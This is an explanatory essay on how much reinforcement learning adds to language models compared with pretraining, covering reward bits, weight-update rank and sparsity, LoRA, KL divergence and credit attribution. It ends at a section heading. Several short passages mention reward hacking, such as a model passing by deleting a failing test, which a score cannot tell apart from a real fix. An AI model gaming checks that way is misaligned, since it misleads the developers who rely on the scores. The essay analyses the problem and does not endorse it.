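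Ord adds that a pass/fail score carries at most one bit, and only when the model passes half the time. Companies that want an agent to succeed 99% of the time have to train it on tasks it can nearly always do, where each score carries about 0.08 bits.

In a follow-up post, *how well does rl scale*, he estimates that reinforcement compute would have to grow about a millionfold to match the gain from one GPT generation to the next. He wrote that this fits the scarcity of information, but scarcity would explain slow scaling only if reinforcement became less efficient as training went on, which longer rollouts could cause. If reinforcement always needed 10,000 times more compute than pretraining for the same result, a graph of performance against the logarithm of compute would shift sideways but keep its slope.

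### Counting the bits in a whole run

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, applied similar reasoning to an actual training run in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). The run used reinforcement on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the scores could supply at most about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The company used this count to predict that reinforcement would need to train very few parameters.

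The article also explains why the calculation doesn't depend on the length of the rollout or the size of the model. A basic policy-gradient update multiplies a direction in parameter space, which depends on the rollout and the current model, by the advantage, which is the score minus the average. The model already contains everything needed to produce the rollout, so only the advantage can add information about which behaviour earns reward. Processing a signal can't add information to it, so the update carries no more information than the entropy of the advantage, however many parameters it changes. If the advantage can take B values, the limit is log₂ B bits.

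For problems with a single right answer, the estimate of 320,000 bits is too high. Attempts that give the same answer get the same score, and at most one of the answers can be right. A group of 32 attempts therefore has at most 33 possible patterns of scores, one for each distinct answer being right and one for none being right. The group's scores carry at most log₂ 33, or about 5 bits, instead of 32, which lowers the run's total to about 50,000 bits.

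For predictive learning, Thinking Machines puts the loss on typical language-model data at around 1 bit per token, a third of Ord's figure. The total loss over the first pass through a dataset is the number of bits a model would need to memorise the whole dataset. Thinking Machines warns that this total overstates what the model has to store to do well on new text, and says measuring that smaller amount is an open problem.

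Ord checked his estimate of 3 bits per token against the capacity of GPT-4, which he took to have about 10¹² parameters and about 10¹³ tokens of training data. He counted the computer memory each parameter occupies, about 30 bits, which gives 3 × 10¹³ bits in total, or 3 bits per token. But the article also cites a finding by Allen-Zhu and Li that neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, the capacity is only 0.2 bits per token, so the model could have stored at most about a fifteenth of the information in the text.

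The answer for the model in the earlier worked example depends on whether we count all the information in a signal or only what the model can retain. That model had 10¹⁰ parameters, 10¹³ tokens of pretraining and 10⁷ rollouts of 10⁴ tokens each.

- At 3 bits per token, pretraining offers 3 × 10¹³ bits. At one bit per rollout, reinforcement offers at most 10⁷, or 0.00003% of the total.
- If all the parameters are active, the model can store about 2 × 10¹⁰ bits. If it kept every bit from reinforcement, they would make up 0.05% of what it stored.

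Reinforcement used 1.3% of the compute in this example, so its share of the information is far smaller by either count. But the two counts differ by a factor of 1,500.

### Denser rewards

A reward with more than two levels can carry more information. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a ceiling of 3.3 bits (log₂ 10) for a score from 1 to 10, and 16 bits for a score stored as a 16-bit number. Ord makes the same point about a 32-bit score but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from one. These ceilings depend only on how many different scores the format allows. A grader that gives nearly everything 8 out of 10 provides far less than 3.3 bits per score on average.

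Scoring each step separately also raises the maximum information per attempt. For 17 × 6, a grader could check 10 × 6 = 60, then 7 × 6 = 42, then the sum, which gives up to three bits instead of one. If an early mistake usually makes the later steps wrong, the three scores overlap and provide less information. Step scores also let a developer reward the correct beginning of an attempt that went wrong later. Patel distinguishes them from value functions, which are networks that estimate the final score partway through a rollout. A value function saves compute because the rollout doesn't have to finish, so it provides more scores per operation, but not more bits per score.

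With a signal at every token, the maximum information per rollout grows in proportion to the rollout's length. On-policy distillation, as in DeepSeek-V4, provides such a signal. A commenter on Patel's essay cited DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo as another example, saying that it learned to predict the move probabilities of a version of itself made stronger by extra search, and so received hundreds of bits per game. This describes the later AlphaGo Zero better than the 2016 program that beat Lee Sedol, which DeepMind had trained partly with policy gradients.

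Tasks often produce richer feedback that ordinary reinforcement discards. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) lists error messages, records of a program's execution, and comments from experts or other models. Schulman points out that the limit of one bit per rollout applies to policy gradients, not to reinforcement learning in general, because some algorithms also train the learner to predict what it will observe. The extra information comes from predictive learning, even though programmers call the whole algorithm reinforcement learning.

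Ye and colleagues tested how much it helps to train on feedback that can carry more information. They trained models on 7,500 requests from real users, such as one for a chapter of a travel guide. In the standard version, a judge model scored each answer from 1 to 10. In the other, the same judge read the answer and wrote general advice, and training moved the model's probabilities towards those it would have had with the advice in its context. Advice of 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry at most about 17,600 bits, over 5,000 times the maximum for the score.

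The improvements were still similar in size. When an 8-billion-parameter model acted as its own judge, scores raised its win rate on one test of open-ended answers by 2.8 percentage points and advice raised it by 5.5. With GPT-4o as the judge, scores raised it by 3.7 points and advice by 2.9. Advice did better on most of the other tests, so the extra information probably helped somewhat, though the two methods also differ in how they update the model. Ye and colleagues warn in a footnote that the ceiling doesn't measure usable supervision.

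### From few bits to little influence

These counts don't show that reinforcement has almost no influence on the finished model, even though it supplies less than a millionth of the bits. One reason is that a signal can contain information that a learner can't use. For example, the product of two large primes determines both primes, so mathematically it contains complete information about them, but no practical learner could recover them from it. *Verification with Transfer* (2026) points to V-information, a measure designed for this situation, which counts only the information that a given class of models can extract.

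Much of the information in pretraining text is also useless for any particular task. Ord gives the example of the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, and Patel gives a sentence that begins "Bob's favorite color is". No model, however capable, can predict the next word, but every such sentence still produces an update. Patel argues that late in pretraining, most of the remaining loss comes from unpredictable words like this, which obscure the few tokens from which the model could still learn something general.

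In July 2026 Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra, which develops open models, used this difference to explain why reinforcement works so well. He at first accepted the argument from scarce bits, and was puzzled that reinforcement often brings strong gains within ten updates. Ten updates of pretraining achieve almost nothing. With batches as large as those of Sheng and colleagues, ten reinforcement updates supply at most 41,000 bits.

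His explanation is that pretraining supplies many bits about how well the model predicts every word, a loss that nobody really cares about, while the few bits from reinforcement all concern success at the task. Pretraining text also contains task-relevant information, but the updates for everything else obscure it. Reinforcement therefore has a higher signal-to-noise ratio for the task.

According to *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), a model that learns from a worked solution can't tell which features led to the right answer and which were just the writer's habits, so it has to learn them all. In reinforcement learning, features that affect the score correlate with it, and the effects of the rest cancel out over many attempts.

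Suppose half of a model's rollouts include a check of the working, and 60% of those pass, against 40% of the others. Subtracting the average reward of 0.5 gives each passing rollout a weight of 0.5 and each failing one a weight of −0.5. Rollouts with a check have a positive weight more often than a negative one, and rollouts without a check have the reverse, so both groups push the model towards checking. This push grows in proportion to the number of rollouts. If a pointless remark appears at random in half of the rollouts, training is as likely to encourage it as to discourage it, and the net push typically grows only with the square root of the number of rollouts. The push towards checking is about twice as large as the typical push on the remark after 100 rollouts, and about twenty times as large after 10,000.

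Millidge goes further and argues that the objective, not the data, must explain reinforcement's efficiency, because training a model to predict successful rollouts works less well than policy gradients. The experiment by Sheng and colleagues counts against this, because their copy, trained with plain next-token prediction, kept up with the reinforced model.

The two findings are easier to reconcile if the noise comes from the text and not from the loss. Sheng's rollouts came from a descendant of the same starting model, so the copy already predicted most of what they contained. The parts it failed to predict were largely those the scores had changed. Web text differs from a model's predictions in many ways that have nothing to do with the task. So Millidge's distinction between relevant and irrelevant bits still holds, but next-token prediction can also have a high signal-to-noise ratio when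 most of what the model fails to predict in the text is relevant to the task.

He also concedes that reinforcement can teach a behaviour only a few bits away from what the base model does, but could not teach a language from scratch. He says this is why developers now rely on mid-training, which uses prediction to bring a model close enough to the desired behaviour for reinforcement to teach the rest.

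In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) built 1,877 artificial tasks in which a model has to diagnose why a training run failed, with partial credit for partly correct answers. Fine-tuning on 1,200 model answers brought the score on the hard tasks to 0.785. Fifteen updates of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, starting from the base model raised it only from 0.311 to 0.314. This shows that reinforcement doesn't always produce quick gains, though fifteen updates is a short run and a longer one might have succeeded.

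Sagtani and Garg then tried reinforcement after the fine-tuning. Sixty updates raised the score by 0.22 points out of 100 on familiar kinds of task, which could have been chance, and by 0.33 points on unfamiliar ones. The model repeated most of its remaining mistakes in every attempt. Identical failures give the policy gradient no learning signal, even if the model might have learned from a single correct answer.

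Ord suspects that because reinforcement supplies few bits, its benefits are narrow. Pretraining on everything people write about improved models at thousands of tasks their developers never had in mind, whereas he expects reinforcement to produce deep skill in the trained tasks and less benefit elsewhere. Millidge also thinks that reinforcement does not generalise far by itself, though he attributes pretraining's apparent generality to the breadth of its text. But in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, a September discussion hosted by Patel (2026), he said that some generalisation from reinforcement is already visible in practice. Counting bits can't show how far a lesson will generalise, because a rule that applies everywhere may take no more bits to state than one that applies to a single puzzle.

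### Information about what?

An observation can carry a lot of information about one thing and none about another, so a number of bits means little unless we specify what the bits are about. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2023) uses mutual information to make this precise. If X is the thing to be learned and Y is what the learner observes, the mutual information is H(X) − H(X | Y), the uncertainty about X before the observation minus the average uncertainty that remains after it.

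Lu and colleagues call the information that matters to an agent its learning target. This might be a good way of acting instead of every detail of the environment. An agent that sought all information equally could spend its whole life watching random static on a television, which keeps supplying new bits but never helps it do anything. Lu and colleagues also recall the decision theorist Ronald Howard's remark that losing all your money on the stock market and eating whale steak for dinner carry the same number of bits if they are equally probable. They bound an agent's regret, the reward it misses while learning, by an expression that grows with the information it needs about its target, not with all the information in its environment.

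Whether a reward bit is all signal, as Millidge claims, also depends on the choice of target. In the example with the checks, half the attempts pass, so each score carries a full bit about whether that attempt passed, but much less about whether checking is a good idea. Suppose the learner starts out thinking it equally likely that checking raises the pass rate from 40% to 60% or lowers it from 60% to 40%. Each score then carries H(0.5) − H(0.6) = 1 − 0.971 ≈ 0.03 bits about which is true. Settling the question takes one bit, so the learner needs at least 35 rollouts, and in practice more. A single textbook sentence could convey the same information, if the model learned to act on it.

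Millidge sets aside the possibility that the reward is wrong, but a score is information about what the grader accepts. In the earlier example of the faulty program, the model can pass by repairing the program or by deleting the test, and a passing score doesn't show which it did. More rollouts give the model more information about what earns a pass, but not about which kind of pass the developer wanted.

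## Measuring how far and in how many directions the weights move

A count of bits gives an upper limit on what a stage of training could have taught a model. Comparing the parameters before and after the stage shows what the training changed, and anyone can do this for an open model if both versions can be downloaded. Byrnes expected reinforcement to make up about 0.01% of the change to the weights. This figure is hard to check, because a change can be small by one measure and large by another, and a small change to the weights can have a large effect on behaviour.

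### Size, sparsity and rank

Most of a language model's parameters are entries in weight matrices, rectangular tables of numbers by which each layer multiplies its input. If W₀ is such a matrix before a stage of training and W₁ is the same matrix afterwards, the weight update is ΔW = W₁ − W₀. Three numbers describe it:

- Relative size is ‖ΔW‖/‖W₀‖, the norm of the change over the norm of the original weights. The norm here is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
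- Sparsity is the share of entries that stay the same, within some tolerance.
- Rank is the number of independent directions in the update. If every row is a multiple of the same row, the rank is one. An n × n matrix has full rank if its rank is n, the maximum.

Suppose W₀ has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 4), so its norm is 5.

| Rows of the update | Relative size | Sparsity | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
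| (0.001, 0) and (0, 0.001) | 0.03% | 50% | 2 (full) |
| (3, 3) and (3, 3) | 120% | 0% | 1 |

The tiny update has full rank, while the update larger than W₀ has rank one. An update can also be very sparse and still have full rank. If training changed every diagonal entry of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and nothing else, 99.98% of the entries would stay the same, but the update would have rank 4,096.

### Sparse updates of almost full rank

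*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models before and after reinforcement. Across ten models and seven algorithms, reinforcement changed only about 5 to 30% of the parameters, while supervised fine-tuning changed 85 to 94%. The paper counts DPO and three similar methods as reinforcement, although these usually learn from answers collected in advance. In four of the reinforced models, the average rank of the updates was between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum.

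The changes were spread fairly evenly across the layers, though *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that most changes in its models fell in the middle layers. Mukherjee's team then trained two of the starting models again, freezing every parameter that the original run had left unchanged. The new models scored slightly higher on average than those from the original run. At least 90% of their parameters ended up with the same values as in that run, so the frozen parameters had contributed very little.

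### Changes too small to store

Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually store these models in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) calculates that a change has to exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight to show up in this format. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. At a typical learning rate for reinforcement, one update moves a weight by about 0.000003, so the stored value changes only after about 26 updates in the same direction.

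Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the parameters received a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99% of the bf16 values didn't change. Training software often keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which the small changes add up, so the updates over a whole run are less sparse than those from a single step. When Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (*RL's Razor*, 2025) repeated their training in 32-bit precision, the sparsity disappeared and the models performed identically.

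Rounding can also make other kinds of training look sparse. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, describes fine-tuning small models on instructions, Wikipedia, code and preference pairs, without any policy gradient. In early runs that stored the weights themselves in bf16, 77% to 98% of the weights never changed.

The measured sparsity also depends on the tolerance. Mukherjee's team counted two values as equal if they differed by at most 0.00001. With a tolerance a thousand times smaller, the sparsity of one model trained with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, falls from 81% to 52%. In *The Path Not Taken* (2025), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues point out that a weight could double from 0.000001 to 0.000002 and still count as unchanged under the original tolerance. They instead checked whether the stored values were identical. Reinforcement left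 36 to 92% of the weights unchanged, compared with 0.6 to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning.

The difference between the two therefore still appears under a better test, but it is partly due to the learning rate. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in reinforcement, most of the sparsity disappeared. Developers usually set the rate lower in reinforcement than in supervised fine-tuning, because large steps make reinforcement unstable.

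Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding exaggerates a real pattern. They compared five reinforcement runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms, and found that the runs had changed many of the same weights. In the layer they examined, they measured the overlap between each pair of runs as the number of weights changed by both, divided by the number changed by either. The overlap was between 0.55 and 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance.

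The training data also affects sparsity, even when the algorithm stays the same. Mukherjee's team found that DPO left 81% of the parameters unchanged in a model that its developers had already fine-tuned on similar answers. When the answers were unlike the model's own, DPO left only 7 or 8% unchanged. This makes sense because a model needs to change less to learn from text to which it already assigns high probability. Because sparsity depends heavily on how familiar the training text is, it is a poor way to tell reinforcement from prediction.

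### Different ways to count directions

We can write any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, each with a strength called its singular value. Strict rank counts every piece with nonzero strength, however weak. Stable rank divides the sum of the squared strengths by the largest squared strength, so pieces much weaker than the strongest add little to it. An update with strengths 10, 1, 1 and 1 has a strict rank of 4 but a stable rank of 1.03.

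Altaf compared such measures on real updates and on random matrices of the same shape. After supervised fine-tuning of a model with half a billion parameters, 97% of the update's directions were at least 1% as strong as the strongest. The figure for random matrices was 99.6%, so by this count the update looked almost random. But its stable rank was 4.5 times lower than theirs, because it had a few strong directions and many weak ones.

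A concentrated update doesn't show that the training taught the model anything useful. The most concentrated updates came from training on Wikipedia articles with the words in random order. Altaf also found that a released fine-tuned version of the open model OLMo 2 was not trained from the main release of its supposed base model. The difference between the weights of these two unrelated models had a stable rank of 0.077 of the maximum, almost the same as the 0.080 for the real fine-tuning update.

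### The rank an update has and the rank it needs

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, limits the rank of an update in advance. Training freezes the original matrix W and adjusts two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. A rank-one update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 8,192 trainable numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

Thinking Machines used rank-one LoRA updates, with about 3 million trainable parameters, to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement on two sets of mathematics problems. The model reached the same peak accuracy as when all of its parameters were trained. Matching full training requires applying LoRA to all the layers, and the best learning rate was about ten times higher than for full training. In supervised fine-tuning, low-rank updates matched full training on small datasets but did worse on larger ones.

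This is consistent with the nearly full rank that Mukherjee's team found, because they measured the rank an update has when nothing restricts it, whereas Thinking Machines tested how much rank training needs. Nothing in unrestricted training limits updates to a few directions, and random differences between batches of rollouts probably account for many of the weak ones. Shenfeld and colleagues got full-rank updates from every algorithm they tried, including supervised fine-tuning.

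Several other experiments support this explanation:

- *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) cites a study that kept only the strongest piece of each reinforcement update and scaled it up to the full update's norm. The resulting model reasoned about as well as the fully trained one.
- *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined models that control robots. Reinforcement made high-rank changes to most of the network but changed one small group of modules with an effective rank of only 6 to 30. Exchanging modules between models showed that these low-rank changes produced a disproportionate share of the improvement.
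- *Behemoth* (2026) tested ways of editing facts in a small model. Updates of very different rank had similar results, so the rank of a full update was not a helpful guide to the rank that LoRA would need.

Morris and colleagues reduced the number of trained parameters much further with a method they call TinyLoRA. It updates a weight matrix by adding UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ, where U, Σ and V contain the strongest rank-one pieces of the original matrix and the P's are fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the v's, which many weight matrices can share. Training 13 of these numbers (26 bytes) by reinforcement raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 76% to 91% on a test of school mathematics. With 120 numbers, the model reached 95%.

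In another table in the same paper, the untrained model scores 88% on this test and the 13-parameter version scores 92%. Part of the 15-point gain may therefore depend on how the researchers ran the test, for example on whether the model gave its answers in the expected format. The average over six mathematics tests also rose, from 40.3% to 50.1%. Full training reached 55.2% in earlier work.

Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% on the school test with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues trained the model on worked solutions from an outside source, and they note that prediction might give different results if the model learned from its own outputs. Mukherjee's results with DPO suggest the same.

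The 13 trained parameters control updates that can change every entry in the adapted matrices. These updates are low-rank and dense, whereas those from ordinary reinforcement were high-rank and sparse. Both can improve a model at mathematics, but they don't necessarily change it in the same way. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that LoRA and full fine-tuning leave weight matrices with very different structures.

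We also have to distinguish where updates fall from where they need to fall. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement avoids the weights most involved in a matrix's strongest directions. When they used a variant of LoRA to force it to update those directions, training often collapsed at high learning rates. Yet TinyLoRA builds its updates entirely from the strongest directions and works well, so reinforcement can evidently use them even if it usually avoids them.

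Thinking Machines had predicted that rank one would be enough because reinforcement supplies so few bits. If that explanation is right, richer feedback should need a higher rank. Gernitis tested this in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, using one score per answer, one per step and one per token. Rank one matched full training in all three cases. But each run had only about 1,600 rollouts, which may be too few for even the richest feedback to exceed the capacity of a rank-one update.

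### Distance without a change in behaviour

The size of an update is also a poor guide to its effect. For example, a network that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3 outputs 6 times the input. Changing the two weights to 4 and 1.5 moves them by 69% of their original norm but leaves the output the same for every input.

Real language models allow similar changes. Zhu and colleagues rotated two connected matrices in an attention layer, the part of a model that relates tokens to one another, so that the rotations cancelled out. They also reordered the layer's components, called heads. Neither operation affects the layer's output, although both can move the weights a long way. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that multiplying one of the two thin matrices in LoRA by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse also leaves their product the same.

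An update of ordinary size can also destroy a model's abilities. Altaf added random numbers to a model's weights, matching the total size of a real post-training update. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 60% to 5%, though a standard measure of the rank of the weights themselves hardly changed.

Comparing the size of an update with that of pretraining adds a further problem, because pretraining starts from random weights. With a different random seed, the model would have started with different weights and probably ended with different ones, but had much the same abilities. The distance the weights moved during pretraining therefore depends partly on an arbitrary starting point.

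A model's weights can move a long way without the model learning anything. The cosine between two sets of weights is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. If both sets have the same norm, the distance between them is √(2 − 2 × cosine) times that norm. For unrelated sets, this is about 141% of the norm, so a model would move that far if we replaced its weights with a new random set.

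Comparisons between later stages are more meaningful because they start from the same trained model. Altaf found cosine similarities of at least 0.99 between the weights of seven base models and those of their post-trained versions. If the norms are equal, the weights changed by at most about 14%. For models specialised in mathematics and code, which had much more training, the similarities were between 0.20 and 0.60, or a change of 89 to 126% on the same assumption.

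Even then, the distances don't add up to a total we could divide into shares. If one stage moves the weights by 3 units and the next moves them by 4 at a right angle, the final distance is 5, not 7. If the next stage partly undoes the first, the final distance is smaller still. So Byrnes's 0.01% corresponds to a single quantity only if we first choose a starting point and a rule for dividing up the distance.

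### Comparing outputs instead

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing what two models are likely to write. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over all possible outputs of p ln(p/q), where p is the old model's probability for an output and q is the new model's. It is zero when the two models give every output the same probability, however different their weights are.

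The half-trained model described earlier gave "Celsius" a probability of 0.60, "Fahrenheit" 0.10 and everything else 0.30. If we treat "everything else" as one outcome, the divergence is about 0.03 when training changes these probabilities to 0.70, 0.05 and 0.25, and about 1.8 when it changes them to 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05.

Shenfeld and colleagues used this measure to study forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and they trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. When both methods reached the same level of success on the new task, reinforcement caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

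To find out why, they built a small network that could classify clothes and tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. They trained it further on the digits alone, in hundreds of runs, and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothes. The table shows how well several measures of change accounted for the forgetting. A value of 1 would mean that a curve fitted to the measure explained all the variation in forgetting between runs.

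| Measure of change | Variation in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task | 0.96 |
| Weight change, largest singular value | 0.58 |
| Weight change, adjusted for each weight's importance | 0.58 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. Some runs with large weight changes caused no forgetting, and some with small changes caused a lot.

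Reinforcement usually changed the outputs less, because the model learned from its own rollouts. In the science task, training only on the model's correct answers, without penalising the wrong ones, behaved much like GRPO. A method that used both right and wrong answers from other sources behaved more like supervised fine-tuning. In the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which correct labels would change the network's outputs the least. When they trained the network to predict those labels, it forgot even less than under reinforcement. So prediction can disturb a model less than reinforcement does if the examples are close enough to what the model already produces.

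KL divergence can also miss important changes, because it is averaged over whichever prompts are used. Suppose reinforcement teaches a model to delete a failing test in one situation out of 10,000, and the divergence in that situation is 5. The average rises by only 0.0005. A harmless new writing style that appears in every answer could raise the average far more.

### What small and low-rank updates show

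The TinyLoRA result is good evidence that most of the model's method for solving word problems was already in the frozen weights, since thirteen trained numbers could not contain such a method. In this case, reinforcement mainly got the model to use what pretraining and earlier fine-tuning had taught it. Morris and colleagues suspect that the Qwen models were pretrained on similar problems, which may have made them especially easy to improve this way. Llama models needed more trained parameters for the same task.

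We can't apply the same reasoning to every reinforcement run. The low-rank experiments covered mathematics in models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer, and a model might learn more from a much longer run on many kinds of task than a rank-one update can hold. Whether an update is sparse or full-rank is even weaker evidence of what a model learned, because rounding, the learning rate and noise all affect the update.

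A small update can also have a large effect on behaviour. Changing 13 numbers produced two-thirds of the improvement that full training gave on the six mathematics tests, and rank-one updates can alter a model's character. If the weights already contain several ways of acting, a small change may be enough to switch the model from one to another.

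## Attributing abilities by adding, removing or exchanging a stage

Researchers can find out how a training stage changed a model's behaviour by comparing models that went through the stage with models that skipped it or went through a different version. The size of the weight update doesn't show how behaviour changed.

### Comparing models that differ in one stage

A researcher chooses a behaviour and a way to score it, such as the share of school mathematics problems a model solves at the first attempt. The researcher then trains or finds models that differ in only one training stage, tests them under the same conditions and takes the difference between their scores. Chance affects every training run, so the researcher has to repeat the comparison with several random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices.

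Exchanging one pretraining text for another, as some experiments on values do, measures the effect of the text, not of pretraining as a whole.

Bansal and colleagues tested all four combinations of two stages, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement. They compared each saved copy of their partly trained model with three models made from it: one given reinforcement only, one given fine-tuning only, and one given fine-tuning followed by reinforcement. On school mathematics, once pretraining had passed about 10 billion tokens, reinforcement alone gave higher first-attempt accuracy than fine-tuning alone and about the same accuracy as both together, so fine-tuning added almost nothing for a model that also got reinforcement. On competition problems, reinforcement alone raised success rates by 5 to 10 percentage points, but they stayed below those from fine-tuning alone.

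The researchers ran four seeds for the earliest copies and reported the best one. Some of these runs failed to improve, though they scored almost the same as the successful runs on the training problems. The best seed shows what reinforcement can do from such a weak start, but the average over the seeds would better estimate what it usually does.

Test conditions can also produce a difference that has little to do with ability. Base models often fail to answer in the expected format, so Bansal's team showed them eight worked examples before each question and gave the post-trained models none. Without those examples, part of the apparent gain in mathematics from reinforcement would have come from learning how to lay out an answer.

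Thinking time is harder to equalise. Reinforced models tend to write much longer answers, so part of their advantage comes from the extra computing they do during the test. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) discusses OpenAI's chart of its o1 model's accuracy on a competition mathematics exam. Accuracy rose from about 33% to 66% with a hundredfold increase in reinforcement compute, and from about 20% to 80% with the same increase in compute at answering time. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axis, and Epoch AI warns against drawing strong conclusions from so few points. A researcher could allow both models the same number of tokens, but a base model may be unable to use them productively, in which case that skill is one of the abilities that reinforcement supplied.

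### Splitting the credit when stages interact

Suppose four versions of a model get these scores on a test:

| | Without reinforcement | With reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Without pretraining | 0 | 0 |
| With pretraining | 20 | 70 |

A model trained with reinforcement alone scores 0 because an untrained model never produces a right answer for training to reward. Reinforcement therefore gets a credit of 0 if we add it first, but 50 if we add it after pretraining, when it raises the score from 20 to 70. Pretraining gets 20 if we add it first and 70 if we add it last.

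Under neither rule do the credits add up to the total of 70. Crediting each stage with what it adds when it comes last gives 50 + 70 = 120, and crediting each with what it adds when it comes first gives 0 + 20 = 20.

The Shapley value averages a stage's contribution over all the orders in which we could add the stages. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. Reinforcement's value is (0 + 50)/2 = 25 and pretraining's is (20 + 70)/2 = 45. These sum to 70, so reinforcement's share is 36%.

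That percentage still depends on a convention. The interaction between the stages is 70 − 20 − 0 + 0 = 50 points, which the model gains only if it has both. The Shapley value splits these points equally for reasons of symmetry, not because of anything we have observed about the model. Since the points depend on both stages together, there is no uniquely correct way to divide them between prediction and reinforcement.

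The split also depends on where we draw the boundaries between stages. Suppose we divide pretraining into web text and code, and the 50 points require both as well as reinforcement. Each of the three then gets a third of the 50, so reinforcement's credit falls from 25 to about 17, even though the model and its score haven't changed.

Choosing the comparison that matches a decision is more useful than taking the Shapley average. For a developer who already has a pretrained model and is deciding whether to pay for reinforcement, the relevant figure is the 50. For someone who wonders whether reinforcement could replace pretraining, it is the 0. The Shapley average includes the case where reinforcement comes first, which matters little to either of them.

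### Elicitation or creation

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement creates abilities or only elicits them, making a model reliably do what it could already do occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* by giving base models and their reinforced versions many attempts at each problem. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The reinforced models scored higher with a single attempt, but the base models matched or beat them when k was large.

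Two made-up problems show how this can happen. A base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After reinforcement, it solves A in 90% and never solves B.

| | One attempt, average | 256 attempts, average |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16% | 99.7% |
| Reinforced model | 45% | 50% |

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 2% chance per attempt therefore becomes 99.4% over 256 attempts. Reinforcement has made this model much more useful but narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

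However, high values of k can overstate a base model's ability. Answers in the American competition AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is far less likely to pass the tests, so guessing can't be the whole explanation.

Other researchers replied that the reinforcement runs were too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia used reinforcement to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded on some tasks where the starting model had failed every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest, and on some mathematics tests the success rate over many attempts stayed flat or fell, as Yue and colleagues would expect.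 The starting model had already learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained with reinforcement, so the experiment measures the effect of further reinforcement, not the effect of adding reinforcement to plain pretraining.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* cites two more results that don't fit pure elicitation. Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement can teach a model to combine skills it has separately, such as computing f(g(x)) when it knows f and g. Sun and colleagues (2025) saw sudden jumps in performance on some problems and complete failure on others.

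The outcome also depends on what the model learned just before reinforcement. When Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned a model first, reinforcement kept raising first-attempt accuracy on school problems, but success over 32 attempts fell slightly. When they applied reinforcement directly to the pretrained model, both measures rose. They suspect that fine-tuning had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, leaving little for it to discover during reinforcement. An experimenter who tested only the usual sequence of stages would conclude that reinforcement narrows a model, but the results without fine-tuning suggest the opposite.

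Part of the disagreement is about how rarely a model can succeed at a task before we say it lacks the ability. A model that gets each step of a 50-step task right 80% of the time completes the whole task about once in 70,000 attempts. Raising its reliability to 99% per step brings the success rate to 61%. The model could do every step from the start, but nobody would have seen it finish the task in an ordinary test. Epoch AI credits reinforcement with enabling models to do tasks that earlier models couldn't do however much computation they used when answering, and agrees with Toby Ord that it did this largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs.

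I think the term "elicitation" fits short problems well, where a few hundred attempts by the base model often include a correct one. For long tasks the term is technically defensible but misleading, because neither a user nor a safety tester would find an ability that shows up once in 70,000 attempts.

### Controlling every stage in chess

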